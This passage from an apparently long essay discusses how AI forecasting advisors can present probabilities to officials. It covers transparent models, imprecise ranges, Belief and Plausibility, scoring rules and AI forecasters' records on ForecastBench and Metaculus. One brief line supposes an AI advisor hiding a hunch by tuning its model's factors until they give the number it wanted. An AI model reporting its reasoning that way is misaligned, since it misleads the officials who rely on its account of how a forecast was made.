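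Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow it. Lewis and colleagues called the study "inscrutable" and found it very hard to trace any calculation from start to finish, which weakened the expert review that should have caught its errors. Some readers mistook its medians for averages and so thought the team was predicting fewer failures than it was. The public and policymakers mostly read the summary, which didn't stress the uncertainties enough. An AI advisor could easily repeat this failure by producing a model with thousands of branches in a few minutes. A model is useful to an official only if she can find the few factors that most affect the answer and see where each came from.

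The reactor study was still useful. Its team found that a problem with one type of valve contributed most to meltdown risk in one of the two reactor designs they examined, and the affected reactors had a remedy by 1978. Nobody had to believe the figure of 1 in 20,000 to fix the valve. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommended using the method to rank dangers and set research priorities, but advised against relying on its absolute probabilities where data were poor.

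Experts continued to disagree about the total even with the whole calculation available. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reports that EPRI, the power industry's research institute, agreed with the panel on most issues but held that the real risk was probably below the study's figure, and in any case less than four times that figure. The NRC now gives this kind of analysis a major role in regulation, together with engineering judgment.

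### Two estimates for the space shuttle

After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing the shuttle on a flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

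The flight record before the accident couldn't show which estimate was closer. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but a run that long was 79% likely even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight. By the time the program ended in 2011, it had lost two vehicles in 135 missions. Two or more losses would be about 39% likely at 1 in 100 per flight, and about a one-in-a-million event at 1 in 100,000. The outcomes eventually showed which estimate was closer, but only after two crews had died. Someone deciding on a launch in 1985 would have learned more by asking each group how it had arrived at its number.

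Paté-Cornell gives an example of such an answer. Before the second accident, she and a colleague analyzed the roughly 25,000 black tiles that shielded the shuttle from heat during re-entry. They divided the surface into zones by four factors: the heat, how much debris struck there, the chance that losing one tile would lead to losing its neighbors, and how badly heat would damage whatever lay underneath. They estimated that the tiles caused about 1 in 1,000 missions to fail, roughly a tenth of the total risk. They also mapped the most critical tiles, and the maintenance team at Kennedy Space Center used the map.

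They considered several improvements, including a better way to attach the insulation on the external fuel tank, since loose pieces could hit the shuttle. NASA adopted some of the measures but not this one. In 2003 a piece of the insulation came off and tore a hole in Columbia's left wing, and hot gas destroyed the shuttle on its return. One reviewer had earlier rejected the study because it wasn't based on "data", by which he meant missions lost because of the tiles, although no missions had been lost that way at the time.

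This is Paté-Cornell's account of her own work, and a single accident can't confirm an estimate of 1 in 1,000. But her model let her identify in advance a specific danger that NASA could have reduced. NASA could not have learned of that danger from a bare number, even one from an advisor with an excellent record.

### Opinions inside the model

Many of the numbers that go into such models are themselves degrees of belief, a practice for which Paté-Cornell cites de Finetti and the risk analyst George Apostolakis. Lewis and colleagues also defended it, noting that the final odds on racehorses are opinions yet match the results remarkably well over time. In the reactor study, experienced engineers had judged individual steps they knew about, rather than simply guessing the chance of a meltdown. The panel asked only that analysts clearly label such judgments, state their limits, and take extra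 care where nobody had any experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's main pressure vessel. The 40% estimate for a drug against 200 viruses is also a judgment about something nobody has experience with.

Kaplan and Garrick, too, define probability as a degree of belief. To give it a scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident of that as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower while blindfolded.

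Kaplan and Garrick disagree with de Finetti about how personal a probability is. They follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two ideal reasoners with the same information must assign the same probabilities. If Jaynes is right, whenever two advisors disagree, either their evidence differs or at least one has reasoned badly, and they should be able to find out which by laying out their models. On de Finetti's view, some disagreement may remain after full disclosure, but disclosure will still show where it lies. Both views are therefore compatible with showing the model, and the practical dispute is mainly over how much of the reasoning behind a number an advisor has to show.

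Labeling a judgment takes more discipline than it seems to. Anderson, Walls and colleagues, in *Quantifying Intra-Organisational Risks*, studied how a British power company collects probabilities from its engineers, who rely on judgment because failure data are sparse. They interviewed only four engineers in depth, but all had at least 20 years of experience. Reviewers sometimes changed an engineer's probability without telling them, and the company had no clear record of who had changed what. The engineers also knew that their numbers could bring investment to their own plants. They interpreted the same task differently too; when asked about three machines that each had to run for 20 years without incident, one engineer thought of 60 years of operation and another thought of 20.

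An official's staff could do similar damage to an exposed model. If they want the air-cleaning program, they can raise the three factors in the colds chain to 50%, 60% and 45%. No single change looks outrageous, but together they almost double the forecast, to 13.5%. Staff should be free to change inputs, because the format is meant to allow it, but the file should keep the advisor's original figures and record who changed each one and why.

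### Reasons a government can give

Engineers show their work mainly so that other engineers can correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, add a political reason. People can ignore someone's odds on the Kentucky Derby, but they can't opt out of a government policy. A government that acts on a forecast therefore has to be able to explain it to them, and it can only get the explanation from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor base this on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think explanation matters most when a policy is expensive and the costs fall unevenly. If the official wanted to make every landlord install air cleaners, for example, the landlords could fairly ask for the reasoning behind the percentage.

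According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to persuade a skeptic in only three ways. The first is induction from past cases, as when an insurer uses the accident records of similar drivers. The second is deduction from a trusted theory of how the event comes about. The third is a subjective estimate, a personal judgment that the forecaster asks the skeptic to trust, usually because the forecaster has a good record.

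The first two work best for asteroid impacts. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones, and they can estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. But titotal adds that nobody can reliably estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect the asteroid.

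Extrapolation is much less convincing without the physics. Researchers have compiled data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and found that attacks become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises. When titotal extended this trend to the entire human population, it gave a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorism would cause extinction within 50 years. Anyone can reproduce this calculation, but titotal advises against taking it very seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the trend has to hold for another seven. If it curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times smaller. A government that published such a model would show how it got its number but give people little reason to believe it.

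Narayanan and Kapoor criticize estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that no past event is similar enough for induction and no theory is good enough for deduction, which leaves subjective estimates. In a 2022 tournament that they consider the most careful exercise of its kind, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. The written rationales contained speculation and almost no quantitative models. Estimates from the general public are even less stable. In surveys that titotal describes, the median answer was 2% when researchers asked for a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when they gave examples of rare events and asked for odds of "1 in X".

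A good track record normally helps people decide which forecasters to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it does for geopolitical forecasts. They deny that it does for forecasts of extinction, partly because, by their calculation, scores can hardly show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of very rare events. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on extinction probabilities, but they don't object to researchers or companies using them.

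The colds forecast is a less extreme case. Fifty years of failed vaccines offer some basis for induction, and the chain of steps offers some basis for deduction, though its first factor is largely a guess. The official could explain to the landlords what she relied on, and they could object to particular parts of it. If the advisor had forecast many medical developments accurately, the official could cite that record too. A verified record is a reason anyone can check, so for common events the political argument doesn't show that a government always needs a model as well. The argument applies most strongly where the policy is coercive and the record is irrelevant or missing.

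The argument is also limited, because the demand for an explanation applies to inaction too. Critics of the reactor study said they could never trust it because its list of possible accidents might be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the same is true of an analysis of what society would do instead of building reactors. Likewise, an official who refuses to use a weak forecast must still decide whether to require the air cleaners, and either choice burdens somebody. If reasonable people can reject the 7%, they can probably also reject the unstated estimate behind doing nothing, though this doesn't make the forecast any better.

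Defenders of forecasting reply instead that numbers are useful even for events without precedent. Two officials who both call a halving "unlikely" may have 2% and 30% in mind, and will discover the difference only if they state their numbers. Advisors can also revise a number as evidence arrives. If one moves from 7% to 25% after a successful trial and another moves from 7% to 8%, they evidently disagreed about what the obstacles were. And people who have committed to numbers on short-term questions can't later pretend they expected whatever happened.

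These are good reasons to ask for a number, and they apply to extinction as much as to colds. But they don't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using such numbers to justify imposing burdens on people. A probability can improve a discussion among advisors and still be too poorly supported to justify a bill to a landlord.

### The chance that the model is wrong

An exposed model has a gap that no amount of detail can close. As Narayanan and Kapoor put it, no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, or what the risk would be in that case. Lewis and colleagues said much the same about reactors. In principle, an analyst could consider every possible model M, calculate the probability P(M) that each one gives, and weight it by the chance Q(M) that the model is right:

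P = Σ P(M) × Q(M)

But somebody has to judge Q(M), because nobody can calculate it. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category covers missing scenarios, but it doesn't help if the listed scenarios have the wrong probabilities or the analyst has overlooked a link between them.

How much this matters depends on the size of the probability. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million. More than 90% of that comes from the possibility of error, so the careful analysis barely affects the total. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the colds model is wrong, and that a halving would in that case have a probability of 17%. The forecast rises only from 7% to 9%. An official can therefore learn a lot about moderately unlikely events from a model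 she only partly trusts, but for very rare events the final number depends mostly on somebody's opinion of the model.

An advisor that allows for its own errors therefore can't present its forecast as simply the output of a calculation. It can report that the model gives 7%, that it has added 2 points in case the model is wrong, and that its forecast is 9%. An official who thinks the allowance is too small can then change it without changing the rest of the calculation. Listing the allowance separately would also make it harder for an advisor to hide a hunch by adjusting the factors until they multiply to the number it wanted, although finding out whether an AI has done this requires separate tests.

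## The argument for ranges: showing how much is unknown

An advisor that raises its forecast from 7% to 9% to allow for errors in its model still gives the official a single number. Some philosophers and statisticians think that thin evidence doesn't support any single probability, and that an honest advisor should therefore report a range.

### Many probabilities in place of one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. You know the first is fair, and you have watched it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. You know nothing about the second coin's bias. If you have to give a single probability of heads for each, you will probably say 50% for both. The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the weight of evidence (how much there is) from its balance (which way it points). The balance is the same for both coins, but the weight is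 much greater for the first, so Joyce would give 50% for the first and a range from 0% to 100% for the second.

Defenders of single numbers reply that the two 50% estimates respond differently to new evidence. One more head hardly changes the estimate for the fair coin, but it should noticeably change the estimate for the other coin. An advisor could therefore convey the weight of its evidence by saying how much a particular piece of news would change its number. That is useful, but it doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin.

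Formally, an imprecise probability is a set of probability functions. Each function is like a committee member who gives a coherent probability for every relevant event. The lowest probability any member gives an event is the lower value of its range, and the highest is the upper value. If the range for a halving of infections is 3% to 15%, the range for no halving is 85% to 97%. The set contains more information than these limits. For example, every member might agree that air cleaning makes a halving more likely while disagreeing about how likely it is.

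The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book made the term "imprecise probability" standard, interpreted the two limits of a range as buying and selling prices. An advisor with a range of 3% to 15% would pay up to 3 cents for a ticket worth $1 if infections halve, sell one for 15 cents or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. The Dutch book argument assumes a single price for buying and selling, but a bookmaker still can't exploit an advisor who has two. The advisor would pay at most 3 cents for that ticket and 85 cents for one worth $1 if infections don't halve, so it would never pay more than 88 cents for the pair, which is certain to return $1.

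The statistician Leonard Smith defends such prices for anyone who relies on an imperfect model. *How might Model-based Probabilities Extracted from Imperfect Models Guide Rational Decisions* (Smith, 2010) considers an insurance cooperative in a coastal village that wants only to break even. If the cooperative treats its model's probabilities as fair odds, its risk of ruin is significantly higher than it would expect, even with a very good model. *Sustainable Odds* (Smith, 2012) describes cases in which customers who know only that an insurer's model is imperfect can bankrupt the insurer. Smith proposes odds whose implied probabilities add up to more than one. The advisor's selling prices of 15 cents for one ticket and 97 cents for the other have this property, and the 12 cents by which they exceed a dollar is the width of its range.

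An insurer can raise its prices or turn a customer away, but an official can't avoid deciding.

### What produced the range

A reader who receives "3% to 15%" needs to know how the advisor arrived at it. It might be a confidence interval for a frequency, which shows how precisely a sample pins down a rate. For example, 200 reactor-years without a meltdown give a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% per year, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no meltdowns. More data would narrow the interval, but the interval is relevant only if future reactors resemble past ones. Nobody has a comparable sample of attempts to halve respiratory infections.

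It might instead be the spread of several forecasts, which can be narrow simply because the forecasters share sources.

When defenders of imprecise probability give a range, they usually mean all the probabilities that the evidence leaves open. A forecast can have such a range even when some of its parts are precise. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a good enough nasal spray will exist and a 50% chance that most people will be willing to use one, but nobody knows how the two are related. The chance of both is 20% if they are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anything from 0% to 40%.

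A wide range of this kind doesn't always mean that evidence is lacking. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin's bias provide plenty of evidence but still leave the range wide. A range can also be too wide to be useful. An advisor that starts at 0% to 100% will stay there whatever it learns, because its committee includes members who are already certain and others arbitrarily close to certainty. Walley accepted this and noted that slightly narrower starting ranges can lead to reasonable conclusions, so an advisor has to rule something out before evidence can help it.

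### Belief and Plausibility

In a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn recommends a related method that separates evidence for an event from evidence against it. He imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

You have seen three of the six sides, and one of them has a star. Your Belief in a star is 1/6, because you know that at least one of the six sides has one. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides could have stars too. If you estimate a probability from only the sides you have seen, you get 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three hidden sides.

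Unlike probabilities, your Belief in a star and your Belief in a blank don't have to add up to one. Lohn illustrates this with a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports 80% Belief in his guilt. The remaining 20% is the chance that her testimony is worthless, and that chance is not evidence that he is innocent.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as

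p = C / (C + N).

The three numbers show how Lohn's two experts differ, even though both give a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe. The first has [0.25, 0.75, 0]. She has no ignorance, so her Belief and Plausibility are both 25%, and a policymaker would gain little by paying her for more research. The second has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. He has almost no evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but its Plausibility is 99.7% because he has almost no evidence against it either. With so little evidence behind his 25%, a little research could change it completely.

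His 25% also depends on Lohn's formula, which leaves out I and so splits the ignorance between the two outcomes in the same proportion as the tiny amount of evidence. An equal split would give almost 50%, and the triplet is more informative than either figure.

Lohn applies the method to a study in which skeptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05%, if the skeptics were 49.95% certain there would be no catastrophe and the concerned group was only 0.15% certain. They would then have disagreed only about the case against catastrophe and about how much is unknown. But the researchers didn't ask for these figures, and Lohn infers from the groups' arguments that their Beliefs probably differed.

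He also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on probability, because combining conflicting evidence can make that interpretation invalid. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and an analyst counts the remaining 85% and 80% as certainty that it won't happen. Dempster's rule, which removes the conflict and rescales what is left, gives a Belief and a Plausibility of about 4%, lower than either expert's figure. Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the analyst instead counts the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, both rules give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%.

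Lohn acknowledges that this variety of results is an important shortcoming, but policymakers can follow his main recommendation without the arithmetic. He wants them to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

### When the range includes the threshold

Suppose the official can spend $1 million on a plan that returns $20 million if infections halve. The plan breaks even at a probability of 5%, so she should go ahead if she accepts the 7%. Now suppose the advisor gives a range for each of the three invented factors behind that number: 0.3 to 0.7 for a good enough product, 0.2 to 0.6 for approval and mass production, and 0.2 to 0.5 for sufficient use and proof of the result.

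Lower value: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012

Upper value: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

The plan has an expected loss of $760,000 at 1.2% and an expected gain of $3.2 million at 21%, so the range alone doesn't determine what she should do.

A defender of single numbers would tell her to average over the ranges. If all values within each range are equally likely, and the factors vary independently, the average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.35, which is 7% again. But this result depends on how she expresses the factors. If she writes each one as "1 in N" and treats all values of N as equally likely, the average falls to about 4.5%, and she should reject the plan. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler uses this dependence to argue that a single probability function can't represent having no opinion.

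Chandler also describes several rules for choosing with a range. Under maximin, the decision-maker picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, so she rejects the plan. Under maximax, she compares the options' highest expected values instead and picks the largest, so she funds it. More permissive rules allow either choice. One of them, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range.

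Maximin sometimes favors acting. Suppose the event is a disaster that would cost $20 million, and $1 million would prevent it. The threshold is again 5%. Doing nothing has an expected loss of up to $4.2 million, while prevention costs $1 million for certain, so maximin favors paying. In both cases, maximin favors the option whose expected result depends less on the unknown probability.

Many people choose this way in an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely than blue. But they also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Maximin explains them because in each case people choose the bet whose odds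 they know. Some later experiments found the pattern less often.

Officials may not want to choose among such rules, and analysts often relieve them of the choice by supplying one number. The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for firm predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. His example in VoxEU is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives congressional leaders predictions of a bill's effect on the budget without any measure of uncertainty. It did so for the major healthcare legislation of 2010, whose effects were very hard to foresee. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski recalls what the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him in 1988: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." A former director of the budget office told him that Congress would be highly displeased to receive uncertain predictions.

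Manski says one harm of such predictions is that planners who trust them don't see the value of further research. In the colds example, the official can see from the ranges which research could help. A failed drug trial would settle the matter if it cut the first factor to 10% or less, because the upper value would then be at most 3%. A successful trial might not settle it, because even if the first factor rose to 100%, the range would be 4% to 30%, and she would also need to know more about approval or use.

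### Turning down a certain gain

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that ranges permit foolish sequences of choices. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know that someone will offer you A, then offer you B immediately after you decide whether to take A.

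Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. But at a probability of 80%, you would expect to lose $5 on A, and at 10%, you would expect to lose $7.50 on B. A permissive rule therefore lets you refuse each in turn and end up with nothing. Someone with a single probability would take at least one, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. An official could make the same mistake by rejecting one proposal in March because infections might not halve, and another in April because they might halve.

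Elga also rejects stricter rules. If you always use the midpoint, you treat a range of 10% to 80% as 45%, which leaves little reason to have a range. A rule that you must accept bet B if you refused bet A would prevent the mistake of refusing both. But B offers the same money at the same odds whether or not you were offered A, and Elga sees no reason for someone who cares only about money to treat the two situations differently.

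Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains that maximin keeps you from refusing both bets if you look ahead to the second choice. If you take A, you will also take B, because both together guarantee $5, while A alone has an expected loss of up to $5. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B, because B alone is too risky. Your first decision is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so you take both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded this. Chandler proved that E-admissibility and two other permissive rules still allow you to refuse both bets, even if you are certain you will choose rationally the second time. Mahtani also doubts that looking ahead is enough to defend ranges. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities will bet in unstable ways, so they can't rely on predictions of their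 own next choice.

Elga's remaining complaint about maximin is that it can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how. You know nothing about whether a certain claim is true, but a friend does. She paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on heads. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 50%. If the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your range for heads becomes 0% to 100%. The same happens if the denial faces up. Under maximin, you would accept a bet before the toss that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, but refuse it after seeing how the coin landed, so you should pay up to $2.50 not to look.

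These are serious problems for anyone who has to act on a range, but they don't show that the evidence supports a single number. An advisor can report a range and leave the decision to the official. The official can avoid Elga's trap by considering related proposals together, or by choosing one working probability from the range and using it for every decision that depends on the event.

### How to score a range

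An advisor that always answers "0% to 100%" can never be wrong. Even "3% to 15%" is hard to check, because the event either happens or doesn't, and neither result falls inside the range.

Ranges for quantities are easier to score. FutureSearch's range for the fall in traffic under the Chicago traffic charge, 5.9% to 20%, is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result. The standard interval score for such a range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If traffic fell by 12%, FutureSearch would score 14.1. If it fell by 25%, FutureSearch would score 14.1 + 50 = 64.1. A forecaster who gave a wider range of 0% to 60% would score 60 in both cases.

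The factor of ten rewards forecasters for reporting honest limits. Raising the lower limit by one point reduces the penalty for width by one point, but adds ten points to the penalty if the result falls below the limit. These effects balance when the chance of a result below the limit is one in ten, which is where the limit should be. Statisticians can also score each limit separately with a quantile score, which uses the same trade-off.

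No such simple rule exists for a range around the probability of a single event. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) discusses earlier proofs that fixed scoring rules can't give forecasters a strict incentive to report their true range. A forecaster who believes the probability is between 3% and 15% may not know which report has the best expected score, because different probabilities in her range favor different reports.

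Singh and colleagues solve this by having the decision-maker first explain how she will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging it or assuming the worst. If she announces only one method, the forecaster can still misreport, because different ranges can give the same result. Averaging, for example, turns both 3% to 15% and 8% to 10% into 9%. So the decision-maker announces several methods and the chance she will use each, which means the forecaster has to get the whole range right. This requires more cooperation than most officials and advisors are used to.

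A simpler check is to pool many forecasts. If an advisor gives 200 events a range of 3% to 15% and 60 of them (30%) happen, its ranges are wrong. An advisor that always says 0% to 100% would pass this test, so advisors should also have to give a single probability for each event, which users can score with the Brier score. Users can then check whether these probabilities are less accurate where the ranges are wider.

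Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, ran a similar check on AI forecasts by training a small language model to turn another model's forecast into a distribution over the event's probability. They couldn't use outcomes alone to train it how wide to make the distribution, because a narrow one and a wide one centered on 60% get the same score whether or not the event happens. So they also trained it on how much human forecasters disagreed or, for questions from a prediction market, how much the price moved.

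On 1,614 later questions, forecasts with wider distributions tended to have larger errors. The original models' stated confidence was a much poorer guide to error. Part of the correlation between width and error arises because these distributions tend to be widest near 50%, where Brier scores are also worst on average. Since the system learned its widths largely from human disagreement, its distributions may be too narrow on questions where forecasters agree only because they all relied on the same poor evidence.

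## Accuracy records of AI forecasters and what they can justify

On the betting-odds view, an official may rely on an advisor's estimate of 7% without hearing any reasons, provided the advisor has done well on similar questions. The best AI forecasters now have records strong enough to make this practical. Whether she should rely on the estimate depends on what those records measure and how closely the scored questions resemble hers.

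### A comparison with forecasts from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 yes/no questions about the future every two weeks. Nobody knows the answers yet, so a model can't have picked them up in training. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that software generates half of the questions from published statistics. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in a given month. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

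In October 2025, superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, but it seems to have done so sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the test gave p = 0.41. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. This result doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real gap.

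There is little human data to compare the AI systems with. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different ones since, so the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, recomputes the scores from the published data. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have known answers so far. On those, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's was −0.0220 in August. The 95% intervals overlap almost completely, running from about −0.035 to −0.002 for the humans and from −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi. Market questions count for half of the overall score, so half of the human benchmark depends on those 57 answers.

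Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasters stopped forecasting two years ago. Its *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters normally work. One superforecaster, in a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, pointed out that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

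The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes the main point, that its own extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Bots against professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids most of these problems by putting the same questions to AI systems and to ten professional forecasters in the same week. The professionals have three days for each question, and they can see one another's forecasts and discuss them. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and can't see what the professionals said. Metaculus then takes each team's combined forecast and scores the probability it gave to what actually happened:

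100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example about 41% where the professionals gave 50%. In spring 2026 the bots scored −1.25, or about 1% less probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer. The professionals were still ahead, but luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

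For spring there is also a 95% interval, from −4.87 to 2.37. It is more informative than a p-value because it shows the range of differences consistent with the 99 shared questions. The bots could be anywhere from about 5% behind to about 2% ahead. When Good Judgment wrote its objections in July, it could still cite Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin", before the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, came out in September (Wilson, 2026).

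These scores are for a team of ten bots that Metaculus picked as the best by their results on other questions. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot. An official therefore can't cite the record of "AI forecasters" as evidence for the system her department bought. Even that system's own record may come from an earlier version, since Metaculus lets developers change their bots during a season.

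If those conditions are met, a record like this is a good reason to use an AI system's probability. An official who would accept ten professionals' combined forecast of whether a bill will pass by March, usually without asking them to prove every step, has nearly the same grounds for accepting a forecast from the best AI systems.

### How much of the number is a market price

Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but ForecastBench gives its main competitors the market's recent price, already a good forecast, in the prompt for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had largely copied these prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price it had received.

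Dominus tested how many competitors had been more accurate than the market price. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, which matters because some of 527 entries will look good by luck.

The benchmark's own documents support the premises of this analysis, but not quite its headline claim that 442 entries lost to the price they were shown. Bastani and colleagues confirm that competitors receive the market price and that ForecastBench uses the market's error to measure difficulty. But they also say that the price in the prompt is typically ten days old. The 442 entries lost to the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the older price). The 527 may also include some of ForecastBench's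 own runs in which the model received no price.

Dominus later gives a fairer figure: 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than if they had submitted the old price unchanged. The stricter test isn't unreasonable for systems with web access, since they could have looked up the newer price.

Cassi and the superforecasters are the main exceptions. Each beat even the newer market price when tested individually, with p = 0.004 for Cassi and p = 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that neither result needs correcting for the 527 tests, because others had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis began. The superforecasters had seen the market price too, and one of them wrote that its 36% seemed about right.

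ForecastBench also runs some of its own models, without web search, twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without it. Converted into Brier scores, the typical result was about 0.24 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and about 0.10 with it. Copying the price would have scored 0.085. So the price accounted for nearly all of these models' apparent skill, and their adjustments to it made the forecast worse.

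Web search doesn't remove the problem, because a system that searches well will find the market's forecasts. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI forecaster on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and found that it only matched the market. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

A market price is often the best evidence available, and an AI advisor can reasonably use one, but the official it advises needs to know that it did. If a market puts the chance of a rate cut at 70% and the advisor says 70% because it read the price, she may mistake one estimate for two independent ones. A record built on market prices is also a poor guide to how well the advisor will do on questions that have no market, which include most questions inside a government department.

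Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so a system can get a respectable score by agreeing with the market that these questions are nearly settled.

An advisor can be less accurate than the market and still be worth consulting. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 past questions, using four openly available models without web search. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecast, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They then combined the two. If g is the existing forecast and f is the model's, the simplest version of the combination is

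g + λ(f − g),

where λ is a weight that they estimate from earlier questions. It is positive if the existing forecast has tended to be too high when the model was below it, and too low when the model was above it. With g = 70%, f = 55% and λ = 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. In a fuller version with all four models and a separate weighting for each source of forecasts, the combination had a Brier score 3.35% better than the existing forecast alone.

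When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first, the amount the models could add to it fell by about half. This suggests that an AI advisor should make and record its own forecast before looking at any market, then look up the price and report both numbers along with their combination. The official can then see how far the advisor disagrees with the market and ask why.

### Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1%

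An accuracy record is a poor guide to forecasts of rare events because ordinary questions dominate it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks.

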